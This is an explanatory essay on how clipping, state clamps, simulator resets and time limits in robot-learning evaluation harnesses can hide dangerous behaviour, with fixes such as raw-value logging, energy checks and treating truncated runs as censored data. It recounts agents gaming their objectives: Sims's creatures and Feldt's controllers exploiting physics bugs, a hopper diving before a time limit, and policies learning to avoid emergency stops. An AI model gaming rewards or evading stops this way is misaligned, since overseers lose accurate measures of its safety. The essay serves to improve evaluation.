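Neural networks usually learn better when their inputs are small and on similar scales. Ray and colleagues tried to keep observations between −1 and 1, found that some still took large values, and suggested shifting and scaling them. A normalizing wrapper does this by subtracting a reading's running average and dividing by its standard deviation, and many such wrappers then clip the result.

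Suppose a force sensor's readings average 20 newtons with a standard deviation of 50, and the wrapper normalizes them and clips the result at 10. Every force above 520 newtons is then recorded as 10. Impacts of 600 and 5,000 newtons look the same in a log of these observations, and the policy also receives the same value for both, so it may respond to them in the same way. If the product uses the same wrapper, the test accurately shows how the policy will behave, but the evaluator still needs the raw force to know how much harm that behavior would do.

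mjlab's *Changelog* records a real case. mjlab is an open-source framework for training robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its walking task used to clip a scan of the ground's height to the range −1 to 1, so ground 2 meters below the sensor gave the same reading as ground 5 meters below. Rays that hit nothing at all gave a reading of about 0. Version 1.2.0, released in March 2026, scales the readings instead of clipping them and returns the maximum distance when a ray misses.

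Clipping can also happen inside the sensor, where moving the recorder to a different place among the wrappers won't help. mjlab's *Sensors* page includes an example of a knee sensor with its output capped at 0.1. According to the same page, when one body part has several contacts at once, a contact sensor keeps one by default. Depending on the setting, this may be the strongest contact, the deepest one, an arbitrary one, or a combined contact with the net force.

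If a robot pinches a person's arm with 500 newtons from each side, the two forces cancel and the net force on the arm is about zero. *Contact and force sensors* describes two sensors in the Genesis simulator, one that returns a yes-or-no contact flag and one that returns the net force. The flag would show that the robot touched the arm, but neither sensor would show how hard it squeezed.

### Contacts between sensor readings

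A harness can also miss a contact completely. Physics simulators advance time in very small steps, and a harness usually runs several of them for each policy action. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* explains that a brief collision can start and finish during those steps.

As with Gymnasium's RepeatAction wrapper, the harness reads the result only after the last substep. A collision that is over by then doesn't affect the reward or trigger a rule that ends the run after an illegal contact.

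If a contact lasts k out of N substeps and starts at a random moment, a single reading per policy step detects it with probability k/N. Safety Gym runs ten substeps by default and computes the cost once at the end. A contact that lasts one substep therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being counted, and a policy that makes ten of them gets an average cost of 1. A vase may still be moving when the code computes the cost, which would reveal the collision. A pillar doesn't move, so a collision that ends before the reading adds nothing to the cost.

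Sensor readings are probably more likely to miss a hard collision than a robot leaning on a wall, because a robot that slams into the wall and bounces off may not be touching it at any reading. In *Missing Contact because of bouncing*, a discussion about the robot simulator Isaac Lab, a user reported missing contacts at high impact speeds. A reply tentatively attributed the problem to sensor timing and the short duration of the contacts. This is only one report, but it suggests that the readings could miss some of the more violent collisions.

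mjlab's solution is to keep a history of the contact forces. Since version 1.2.0, its sensors for self-collisions and illegal contacts store readings from the last several substeps. The developer sets `history_length` to the number of substeps per policy step, so that the history covers the whole interval. The reward and the stopping rule then check whether the force exceeded a threshold in any substep. In the documentation's example, the threshold is 10 newtons.

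This catches the brief collision, but the example code again reduces the forces to yes or no. A contact at 11 newtons and one at 5,000 both count as yes, and the gentle policy's contacts at 5 newtons don't count. To preserve the severity, the harness could also log the largest force in the history at each policy step, which takes one extra number per sensor.

Averaging over the substeps would hide how hard a brief impact was. Version 1.3.0 of mjlab, released in April 2026, can evaluate a metric at every substep, but it averages the values within each policy step and then, by default, over the episode. Suppose a robot hits someone once with 5,000 newtons, for one of four substeps, during an episode of 1,000 policy steps. The average is 1,250 newtons for that step and 1.25 newtons for the episode. A robot that pressed gently on the person with 5 newtons throughout the episode would average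 5 newtons and look four times as bad.

Since version 3.5.0, released in February 2026, MuJoCo has also let designers make a simulated sensor update less often than the physics. This is sensible if the real robot's sensor is slow, because the policy should get the same information in the test as in use. But in simulation, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on that sensor. Genesis, for instance, provides a noiseless "ground truth" reading alongside the ordinary one, and a harness can store both.

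### Keeping the raw values

Clipping is easiest to justify in training. Many learning algorithms change the network by an amount that depends on the gap between the actual and predicted reward, so one reward of −500 can overwhelm many small, useful updates. LeggedGym-Ex recommends keeping rewards between 0 and 1 for similar reasons, and warns that a reward term with too large a scale can dominate the total.

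Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't change its network, so a huge number in the log can't destabilize it. If the policy expects clipped observations, the harness can keep supplying them while it writes the raw ones to a separate field. In Safety Gym, a developer would only need to copy the graded costs before the code overwrites them, and record the contact forces too. mjlab 1.3.0 includes a recorder that can log arbitrary data from the environment.

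Raw values from a simulator aren't always trustworthy. The peak force in a collision depends on the stiffness of the simulated surfaces and the size of the time steps, and numerical errors can produce values that are far too large. Clipping makes it harder to tell a violent impact from a numerical error, because both can be recorded as the same limit value.

Recording impulse as well as force helps, because impulse, which is force multiplied by duration, usually depends less on the simulator's settings. A force of 5,000 newtons for 5 milliseconds gives an impulse of 25 newton-seconds, enough to stop a 25-kilogram robot moving at 1 meter per second. If the log shows 2,500 newton-seconds for that robot's collision with a wall, the fault is probably in the simulation.

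## State clamps, simulator checks and physics-engine exploits

Many numerical errors are harder to spot than an impossible impulse in the log, partly because simulators and harnesses suppress them. A state clamp lowers a speed that has grown too large, and an automatic check restarts the simulation when a value becomes invalid. These measures keep one bad calculation from ruining days of training. But they can also hide that an agent has learned a movement that only works because the simulated physics is wrong, or that a collision was violent enough to make the physics fail.

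### How a simulated contact can create energy

MuJoCo's *Simulation* lists the order of operations in one physics step. The engine checks the positions and velocities, detects collisions, computes the forces and resulting accelerations, checks the accelerations, and then advances the simulation. With the simplest integration methods, the forces stay constant for the whole step, even if the real forces would change a lot in that time.

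Contacts are especially difficult to simulate because the force can go from zero to thousands of newtons within a fraction of a millimeter. A simple model treats contact as a stiff spring that pushes two bodies apart whenever they overlap. MuJoCo uses a more elaborate soft-constraint model, but the spring is enough to show what goes wrong.

Suppose the spring has a stiffness k of 1,000,000 newtons per meter and the time step h is 0.001 seconds. Let x be a part's height above the floor, so that x is negative when the part overlaps the floor. Semi-implicit Euler, MuJoCo's default integration method, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

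v_new = v − (k/m) h x

x_new = x + h v_new

If the spring stayed attached all the time, each step would apply the same linear rule to x and v. The factors λ by which the motion can grow per step satisfy

λ² − (2 − (ωh)²) λ + 1 = 0, where ω = √(k/m).

The two factors multiply to 1. When ωh is below 2, both have size 1, so the part oscillates without gaining energy over time. When ωh is above 2, one is larger than 1 and the oscillation grows with every step.

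For a 1 kg part, ω is 1,000 per second and ωh is 1.0, which is stable. For a 0.1 kg part, ωh is about 3.2 and the factors are about −0.13 and −7.9, so if the spring were permanently attached, the oscillation would grow almost eightfold every millisecond.

A contact spring only pushes, so the light part flies off before that can happen, but it leaves with extra energy. Suppose the part hits the floor at 1 m/s, and the engine first registers the overlap at a depth of 0.5 mm. The spring pushes with 500 newtons for a full millisecond, which changes the part's velocity by 5 m/s. The part leaves at 4 m/s, with 16 times the kinetic energy it had on impact. In reality, the spring would have stopped it at a depth of 0.32 mm. The simulated part goes deeper only because the engine applies no force until the next step.

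The 1 kg part takes three steps to turn around in the same collision and leaves at 1 m/s, as it should.

The energy the light part gains depends on when in the step it touches the floor. If its first recorded depth can be anything up to 1 mm, it leaves the floor at between 0.1 and 9 m/s, and at 90% of those depths it leaves faster than it arrived. An agent that can adjust the timing of its movements could learn to land at a moment when it gains energy.

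### What a speed clamp does to the record

Now suppose a developer clamps the part's speed at 5 m/s. The table shows the speed after each bounce, assuming the part falls back as fast as it left and the engine always registers the overlap halfway through a step's worth of travel.

| Moment | 1 kg, no clamp | 0.1 kg, no clamp | 0.1 kg, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bounce | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
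| After the first | 1 m/s | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| After the second | 1 m/s | 16 m/s | 5 m/s |
| After the third | 1 m/s | 64 m/s | 5 m/s |
| After the tenth | 1 m/s | 1,048,576 m/s | 5 m/s |

The fault is obvious in the unclamped record of the light part. It is harder to see in the clamped record, where every value is finite and 5 m/s is an ordinary speed for a small part. But the part settles into a regular bounce about 1.3 meters high, even though it first lands at 1 m/s, the speed it would reach by falling only about 5 cm.

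Energy readings taken after the clamp won't help much either. Once the bounce has settled, each contact throws the part out at 20 m/s and the clamp cuts that to 5 m/s. The part then has the same kinetic energy before and after every bounce, as a perfectly elastic ball would. To expose the fault, the harness has to record the speed before clamping, or at least how often the clamp acts and how much speed it removes.

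A state clamp, unlike a clipped log entry, changes what happens afterward, because the simulation continues from the altered state. This can hide hazards that have nothing to do with numerical errors. A robot that steps off a 3-meter ledge should land at about 7.7 m/s. If the same 5 m/s clamp applies to the whole robot, it lands with 42% of the correct kinetic energy, and every drop of more than about 1.3 meters ends at the same impact speed. An evaluator who estimated damage from the landing force would conclude that high falls are no worse than moderate ones.

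MuJoCo has a narrower state clamp for actuators with an internal activation level, such as simulated muscles. DeepMind's *engine_forward_test.cc*, a file of automated tests from version 2.2.2 of the engine, shows how it behaves. A constant control signal raises the activation from 0 to its limit of 1 in 99 steps. The activation stays at 1 while the signal continues for about another hundred steps, then starts falling as soon as the signal reverses. The later motion therefore doesn't show how long the controller had been pushing against the limit.

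Another test in the same file shows that a clamp can suppress a warning. It puts two motors on one joint and limits one motor's control to the range −1 to 1. An extremely large control value on the unlimited motor triggers a warning about a huge or invalid number. The same value on the limited motor triggers no warning, although NaN ("not a number") still triggers one. MuJoCo leaves the requested control value intact in memory, so a harness can log it even when the motor doesn't carry it out.

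### Why optimizers find the errors

Suppose random movements trigger a useful physics error once in a million runs. A person who watches 100 runs will almost certainly not see it. A training program with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel would reach it after about 244 rounds on average. If the error increases the reward, the learning algorithm makes those movements more common.

Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, observed that bugs that let energy leak into a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which presents a set of benchmark tasks built on MuJoCo, calls this Sims' Law. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, because an algorithm has to find the bug during its search and exploiting it has to raise the algorithm's score. But the known cases show that neither condition is especially hard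 to meet.

Many of these cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. The evolution strategy in the gridworld experiments belongs to the same family. The organizers picked the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that exploits happen in many kinds of simulator but weak evidence of how often they do.

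Two of the examples come from Sims's own creatures. When he wanted them to swim, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. His simulator used a simple Euler method that worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors during fast motion, so the twitching gave the creatures free energy and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he wanted them to jump, some knocked corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

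In the video game NERO, players placed walls to teach evolving robots to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up the walls.

Fixing one error in a physics model may just lead a search algorithm to another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. After they patched the model, the algorithm found a different way to violate physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

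The case most relevant to safety is a 1997 simulation of aircraft braking. Robert Feldt wanted to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. A good controller would stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Some controllers produced forces so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulation recorded no stress and gave them a perfect score, even though they would have torn the aircraft apart.

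Clipping would have been better here, because replacing the overflowing force with the largest number the program could store would have given the controller a terrible score. A score can still reveal a failure after a value is altered, as long as the altered value counts as bad.

In a more recent example, from 2021, researchers automatically tuned the settings of a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated running cheetah. Such an algorithm learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, by one of the researchers, presents the result as simulator exploitation, and DeepMind added it to its list of agents that satisfy the literal terms of a task in unintended ways. Automatic tuning may make such results more likely because it adds a second search for whatever settings give the highest simulated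 score.

People usually noticed these exploits because the motion looked wrong or the score was too good. Feldt became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately for a problem he expected to be hard. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. In *dm_control*, a 2020 paper on DeepMind's software for building such tasks, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues call visual debugging "often critical" when an agent finds an exploit in the physics.

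A state clamp weakens both signs. A creature that flies across the screen at 1,000 m/s attracts attention, while one that moves at a steady 5 m/s may look like a success. Limits on the reward can have a similar effect on the score. In the Control Suite's cheetah task, the reward rises with speed up to 10 m/s and then stays at 1. This removes the incentive to exploit the physics for speeds above 10 m/s, but a cheetah running at an impossible 100 m/s would get the same score as one running at 10 m/s.

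### What engines do when the numbers go bad

When a simulation becomes unstable, its values can become NaN or grow too large to store. The engine or harness then has to intervene, because a calculation that uses an invalid number usually produces another.

MuJoCo's standard stepping function automatically resets the simulation if its checks find a value that is invalid or too large. The reset returns every body to the model's reference position and sets the other state variables, including the simulated clock, to zero. The program that called the function can continue without responding to the reset.

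This behavior is convenient for someone adjusting a model by hand, but in an evaluation it can give a catastrophic failure a high score. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, up to 1,000. At step 400 it hits a wall so hard that the simulation becomes invalid. MuJoCo puts it back in its reference pose, which for a walking robot is often a standing one. If the harness doesn't check for the reset, the run continues with an undamaged robot, and the final score may be close to 1,000.

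MuJoCo counts its warnings, but a reset clears the counters, so a harness that reads them only at the end of a run may miss warnings from before the last reset. By default, the engine also prints a message and writes it to a log file the first time each type of warning occurs. The message doesn't affect the score or appear in the rollout record unless somebody adds code for that.

A harness can catch these resets with little overhead by copying the warning counters after every step and checking that the simulated clock has moved forward. If the clock reads 0.4 seconds after one step and nearly zero after the next, something has reset the simulation. The harness should then end the run, mark it as a physics failure and save the last valid state. It should also install its own log handler, a function that receives MuJoCo's warnings and errors as they arise.

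Automatic error handling is harder to avoid in simulators that run on graphics processors, because thousands of robots share one training program and an error in one can stop all of them. mjlab offers a rule that ends a robot's run when it finds an invalid number, so that robot can restart while the others continue. The documentation calls this a "band-aid solution". If invalid numbers appear whenever a robot tries to grasp an object, every attempt will end the run, and the policy will never learn to grasp.

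The same rule creates a blind spot in evaluation. If grasping is also when the robot might crush something, the runs will stop just before the evaluator can find out. mjlab counts these endings under a separate label, so an evaluator can notice the pattern. A harness that merges them with ordinary falls, or saves only the total reward, would hide it.

mjlab has a second tool, called NaN guard, that saves the simulation state when an invalid number appears. Saving the state is more useful than saving the actions, because the GPU version of MuJoCo that mjlab uses doesn't yet guarantee the same output for the same input. A replay of the recorded actions might not reproduce the failure. The ordinary version of MuJoCo is deterministic, so there a complete saved state and the same actions should be enough.

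Users of NVIDIA's robot simulators, which run on the PhysX engine, have reported similar breakdowns during training. yunseok1106, in *[Error] [omni.physx.plugin] PhysX error*, described a simulated robot with a closed-loop structure that suddenly "exploded" during reinforcement learning. In another forum thread, *Invalid PhysX transform detected*, a user training a robot got warnings that turned out to involve infinite or invalid numbers in the positions of simulated objects. These reports show that current simulators still produce invalid states during ordinary training, so how a harness handles those states affects real results. Both are individual support requests, and neither shows that an agent had learned to cause the fault or gained anything from it.

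### When the agent exploits the correction

Code that repairs an impossible state can become a source of reward. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by setting its time step according to the number of cells. It treated large robots as less stable and simulated them in finer steps than small ones.

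The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator use a large time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The engine corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which added energy. By repeating the cycle, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping at ground contact and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

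The problem was that the robots' design influenced when and how strongly the corrective force acted. The time-step rule and the force were not obvious mistakes, because larger simulated bodies often need smaller steps and an engine has to separate overlapping bodies somehow.

A speed clamp can be exploitable in the same way, because it removes momentum without applying an opposite force. Suppose a 50 kg robot on a frictionless floor throws its 2 kg arm forward at 10 m/s. The arm gains 20 newton-seconds of forward momentum, and the rest of the robot gains the same amount backward. If a clamp then cuts the arm's speed to 5 m/s, 10 newton-seconds of forward momentum disappear. When the arm comes to rest relative to the body, the whole robot is sliding backward at 0.2 m/s, although nothing outside it has pushed it. Repeated swings would add more speed.

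In this example, every log entry could stay within the limit. The robot would appear to have found an unusual way of moving across a slippery floor, and a policy trained this way would fail on a real slippery floor.

Limiting the speed at which an engine separates overlapping bodies prevents the violent ejection in the bouncing example, but it can also make a hard collision look soft. If a robot's fist ends up 5 cm inside a simulated person's chest and the engine separates them at no more than 1 m/s, the separation takes at least 50 milliseconds, which may look more like a push than a punch in the record. The depth of the overlap would show the difference, so an evaluator should log the greatest depth as well as the contact force.

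### Real hazards that look like numerical faults

Violent events are more likely than gentle ones to make a simulation produce invalid numbers. A fast robot travels further into an obstacle during one time step, the contact force is larger, and any numerical error starts with more energy. Discarding every run with invalid numbers therefore removes some of the most dangerous runs.

Suppose a robot slams into a shelf in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and 15 of those collisions make the simulation invalid. If the harness drops those 15 runs as numerical faults, the evaluator counts 5 collisions in 985 runs, or about 0.5%, when the correct rate is 2%. A policy that hits the shelf even harder might break the simulation in all 20 runs, and the evaluator would then count no collisions.

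Counting every invalid run as a dangerous act would be the opposite mistake. It would make a policy look unsafe because of a badly chosen time step. In the bouncing example, the extra energy is unrelated to the policy's goals or to how the real part would behave.

The states just before the failure usually help distinguish a real collision from a numerical fault. If the robot was already moving toward the shelf at 3 m/s while all the numbers were still valid, the collision was real, even if the simulated force afterward was nonsense. If the robot was standing still and one finger suddenly reached 200 m/s, the fault is probably numerical. Making this distinction requires a record of every physics step in the last fraction of a second, not just one state per policy action.

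The stopping rule may also use slightly old information. In mjlab, rules that end a run use values from one physics step earlier for some quantities, such as the positions of body parts. That delay is harmless for ordinary motion, but during an instability that grows eightfold per step, a value that has just reached 80 would still appear as 10.

Some runs will remain ambiguous. It's safer to report them separately, and to give the percentage of unsafe runs both with and without them, than to assume they were harmless. In the shelf example, the range would be 0.5% to 2%.

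### Energy checks

Developers can test for physics errors without knowing which exploit an agent might have found. Most exploits of the kind Sims described add energy, so a harness can compare the energy in the simulation with the energy that should be there.

MuJoCo can compute kinetic and potential energy at every step, and its documentation links instability to increasing energy. In a system with no motors, friction or contacts, total energy should stay constant. DeepMind's test file simulates a pendulum of this type for 500 steps with three integration methods. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the forces several times per step, has the smallest energy error, and Euler has the largest.

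A robot uses motors and loses energy to friction, so its total energy rises and falls for legitimate reasons. The check then has to include the work done on it:

unexplained energy = change in total energy − work done by motors and other outside forces + energy lost to friction and damping

A large positive value means that the simulator has created energy. If the losses are hard to calculate, the evaluator can leave them out and look for steps in which the robot gained more energy than the motors supplied. In the first bounce of the light part, the energy rises from 0.05 to 0.8 joules with no motor. The check needs a small tolerance because a contact spring stores energy for a moment and even a stable integration method makes small errors.

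The harness should measure energy before any state clamp acts, as the regular 5 m/s bounce shows. MuJoCo's inverse dynamics calculation can also help find a clamp afterward. It works out the force needed to produce a given motion, and the larger the outside force that nothing in the model explains, the more badly the motion violates physics. In the bouncing example, slowing a 0.1 kg part from 20 to 5 m/s within a millisecond takes 1,500 newtons. No motor or surface supplied that force, so the clamp would stand out.

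A related MuJoCo diagnostic compares the forces from its forward and inverse calculations. It detects when the engine's iterative solver stopped before reaching an accurate answer. It doesn't test whether the time step is small enough, because both calculations concern the same instant.

### Smaller time steps

If a movement works only because of the time step, a smaller step should change the result. The light part in the example becomes stable at steps below about 0.63 milliseconds.

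A time step below the stability limit can still give inaccurate results. At 0.5 milliseconds, ωh is about 1.6, but a part that hits the floor at 1 m/s can leave at anything from 0.67 to 1.5 m/s. This is because the limit applies to a spring that stays attached, while a contact switches on and off. At 0.1 milliseconds, the bounce conserves energy to within about 3%. An evaluator should therefore reduce the step several times, rather than halving it once, and check whether the result stops changing.

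The policy should keep acting at the same rate during this test. Otherwise the test would also change the policy's reaction time, and a drop in performance could come from that or from the change in physics step. If the policy normally chooses an action every 20 milliseconds, a step of 1 millisecond means 20 physics steps per action, and a step of 0.1 milliseconds means 200.

Developers also need to check that the new setting has taken effect. In mjlab, a time step set in a robot's own model file has no effect once the robot joins a larger scene. The software warns about this, but a developer who misses the warning could run the same simulation twice and conclude that the result doesn't depend on the time step.

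Reducing the time step from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds takes roughly ten times as much computing, which is why Tassa and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between stability and speed. Training can often continue with the coarse step while the evaluator reruns a sample of test episodes with the fine one. The sample should include the highest-scoring runs and those in which a clamp or check was triggered, because an exploit is most likely to show up there.

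Tassa and colleagues tested the Control Suite's tasks by training several kinds of agent on each one and revising its design until they judged the physics stable and impossible to exploit. This is a sensible way to find errors, since an optimizer is better at finding them than a person. But an agent with a better algorithm or more training may still find an error that the original agents missed.

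### Replay in another engine and on hardware

Reducing the time step doesn't remove every simulator error. The collision bug that propelled Sims's jumping creatures, for example, might have been present at any step size. A second physics engine, written by different people, is less likely to contain the same bug.

The simplest method is to run the policy in the second engine from the same starting positions and compare success rates, top speeds and collision counts. Comparing exact motions works poorly over long runs. Small differences in a physical system can grow exponentially, so even two correct engines may soon give different positions for every leg.

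For one suspicious event, a short replay is more informative. The evaluator takes the state from a tenth of a second before the event, loads it into the second engine and applies the same actions. If a robot jumps 3 meters high in one engine and 20 cm in the other, at least one of them is wrong. The test doesn't show which, and differences in friction or contact stiffness can produce a gap without any bug. An energy check in both engines would help to find the cause. Agreement between the engines is weaker evidence if both simulations use the same faulty robot model or the same speed clamp, so the evaluator should switch off any clamps in the replay.

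A real robot has no integration errors, and Interconnects notes that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behavior. A wiggle that lets an agent climb simulated walls will only rub against a real one. But a policy can also fail on hardware because of worn gears, slow sensors or an inaccurate estimate of the robot's weight, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the agent exploited the simulator's physics.

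A policy that learned to gain free energy by twitching in a simulator will send the same rapid commands to real motors, where they may overheat a joint or shake a part loose. It therefore makes sense to do the energy and time-step checks before testing on the robot, and to start those tests with low torque limits and nobody nearby. The results should include the torque limits, as they would for tests in a simulator.

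## Timeouts and step limits: failures that come after the cut-off

An energy check can only examine the part of a run that the harness simulates. Suppose a warehouse robot's gripper motor overheats after 25 minutes of continuous work, making the robot drop whatever it is holding. If the harness stops every run after 10 minutes, this failure will never occur in the test, no matter how many runs the evaluator does.

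Every harness needs a time or step limit, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run forever. An evaluator can correct for the limit if the risk of dangerous behavior stays constant over time, but not if it grows, because the short runs don't contain the necessary information.

### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium flags a termination when a run ends because of the state the agent reached, and a truncation when a limit ends a run that could have continued. Towers and colleagues point out that OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two.

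The difference between termination and truncation matters to any learning algorithm that estimates future rewards. In theory, a terminated run enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0, so the value of that state is 0. A truncated run stops in an ordinary state, with rewards and dangers still ahead.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what the algorithm should do in each case. Let v(s) be its estimate of the discounted reward to expect from state s onward. After the agent moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the previous state toward a target y:

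y = r, if the run terminated at s′

y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including when a time limit stopped the run

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it can walk forever, every upright state is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. When a time limit stops the robot while it is still upright, the correct value target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the harness reports the timeout as a termination, the target is 1, the same as for a step that ends in a fall.

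The opposite mistake is probably worse for safety. If the harness records a fall as a timeout, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the fallen state. No run continues from there, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the network gives the fallen state about the same value as a similar upright one, training barely penalizes the robot for falling.

The rule above applies to tasks with no natural end. When a task lasts a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues treat the limit as part of the environment, so the target at the limit is just r. The agent then needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise the same state is sometimes the last one and sometimes not, and the estimate converges to an average that is wrong in both cases.

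They show the difference in a small gridworld with a reward of 50 in one corner, 20 in another, and a three-step limit. An agent that didn't know the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there before the limit. An agent that knew the time stayed where it was in those cases. A third agent, which treated timeouts as truncations, learned to head for the larger reward from anywhere, which is the right policy if there is no limit.

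Knowing the time limit can also make an agent behave more dangerously. In another environment from the same paper, a car is stuck in a queue nine slots from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot and carries no risk. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the run. The only reward is for reaching the exit. With plenty of time, the car should stay in the queue. With exactly nine steps left, it has a 0.2% chance of reaching the exit by staying and a 13% chance by overtaking every time, so overtaking is the best policy.

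The clearest example of a time limit masking a failure is a simulated one-legged hopper with a limit of 300 steps. When the hopper was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The dive raised its score by gaining distance. The hopper learned to dive because of the limit, and it would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the run ended before the fall could be recorded.

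Short training runs don't have to produce policies that fail after the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues handled timeouts as truncations and trained a hopper in runs of only 200 steps. It could then hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They could only find this out by testing it with a much longer limit than in training.

### Emergency stops

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that labeling an emergency stop as a termination can ruin a policy, even though the label seems natural because something about the situation made a supervisor press the button. They fine-tune an existing policy on emergency stops, normally with a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 for any other step.

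One experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently. The researchers labeled each stop as a termination. They set every reward to 0, including for stops, so the policy should not have changed. It learned to avoid stops anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

This happened because a terminated run forfeits everything the policy could have earned later, and that loss outweighed the rest of its objective. They solve this by ending the run but treating the stop as a truncation. The target becomes −e + γ v(s′), where e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise, so the policy loses only 1 point for a stop.

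Counting only emergency stops would have made the ruined policy look like an improvement. Some policies that learned only to avoid stops kept the lander away from the ground, which satisfies a rule against descending too fast. Pronovost and colleagues detect this problem by also testing each policy without a supervisor and checking whether it completes the task.

Stopping a run also prevents anyone from learning what would have happened next. The researchers simulated a supervisor who sometimes stopped runs for no reason. When these false stops were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of runs of normal length, the success rate of policies trained with the researchers' method fell from 99% to 61%. When the supervisor instead failed to react on 99% of the steps that called for a stop, the success rate was still 95%. False stops did far more damage because they remove all the later states, which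 in this task include the landing, while a missed stop only weakens the training signal.

### Truncated runs as censored data

Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it ends before the event they are studying. When a medical trial stops after five years, the researchers know only that a surviving patient lived longer than that. If a harness stops a run at step 1,000 before the agent has failed, the evaluator knows only that the first failure would have come later, if at all.

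The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails on the next step, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is a constant p, the probability of a failure within L steps is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If a policy is expected to fail once per 5,000 steps, p is 0.0002. The same policy then fails in 18% of runs with a limit of 1,000 steps and in 86% of runs with a limit of 10,000.

To estimate a constant hazard, the evaluator divides the number of failures by the total number of steps in all runs, including those that never failed. In 300 runs of up to 1,000 steps, this policy would fail about 54 times in about 272,000 steps, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 5,000. If the evaluator discarded the truncated runs and averaged the time to failure in the other 54, the result would be about 480 steps, while the true average is 5,000.

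Suppose all 300 runs finish without a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per run, because a policy with that rate would produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. If the hazard is constant, the rate could be as high as about 10% for runs ten times as long, and 63% for runs a hundred times as long.

These extrapolations fail if the hazard changes during a run. Suppose it is zero until step 1,500, when a disk fills up or a joint overheats, and 1 in 5,000 per step after that. Then 82% of 10,000-step runs would fail, but no 1,000-step run would. After a million 1,000-step runs, an evaluator who assumed a constant hazard would have seen a billion steps without a failure and would conclude that the hazard was at most about 3 in a billion per step.

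The table compares two ways to spend up to a million steps, by the number of runs that would fail on average.

| Chance of failure | 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps | 100 runs of up to 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 on every step | 181 | 86 |
| 1 in 5,000 on every step after 1,500 | 0 | 82 |
| 1 in 100 on the first step only | 10 | 1 |

In the first row, the long runs show fewer failures only because a run stops when it fails, so they use less than half as many steps. Many short runs are better for finding dangers that depend on the starting situation. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of danger to expect should do some long runs and some short ones.

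The formulas are also valid only if runs end for reasons unrelated to the danger. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but an emergency stop doesn't, because a supervisor intervenes when something is about to go wrong. Limits on memory or running time can have the same problem. An agent that starts hundreds of processes on a shared server will probably run out of memory sooner than one that works carefully, so the runs that hit the limit may be the most dangerous ones.

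### After the first failure

Many harnesses also stop a run as soon as it fails, which hides how bad the consequences would have been. The hopper's run ends when its height drops below 0.7 meters, so it may end before the body hits the ground. A similar rule in a test of a larger robot would give the same label to a robot that crumples on the spot and a robot that topples onto a bystander.

The same problem affects language-model agents. Suppose a harness ends the run when the agent deletes a protected file. The run correctly counts as a failure, but nobody learns whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and restored the file, or gone on to delete the backups.

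Stopping at the first failure makes sense in training, where the time is better used for a new attempt. In an evaluation, the harness can record the failure for the score and let the run continue for a while. This adds little time if failures are rare.

### Limits on turns and tokens

Harnesses often place several limits on a language-model agent at once, such as limits on turns, running time, computer memory and *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, a limit can stop the agent before it succeeds.

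In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual limits cut off. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. These counts gave them a curve of average performance against tokens, which they could compare with the limits other evaluators typically use.

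| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
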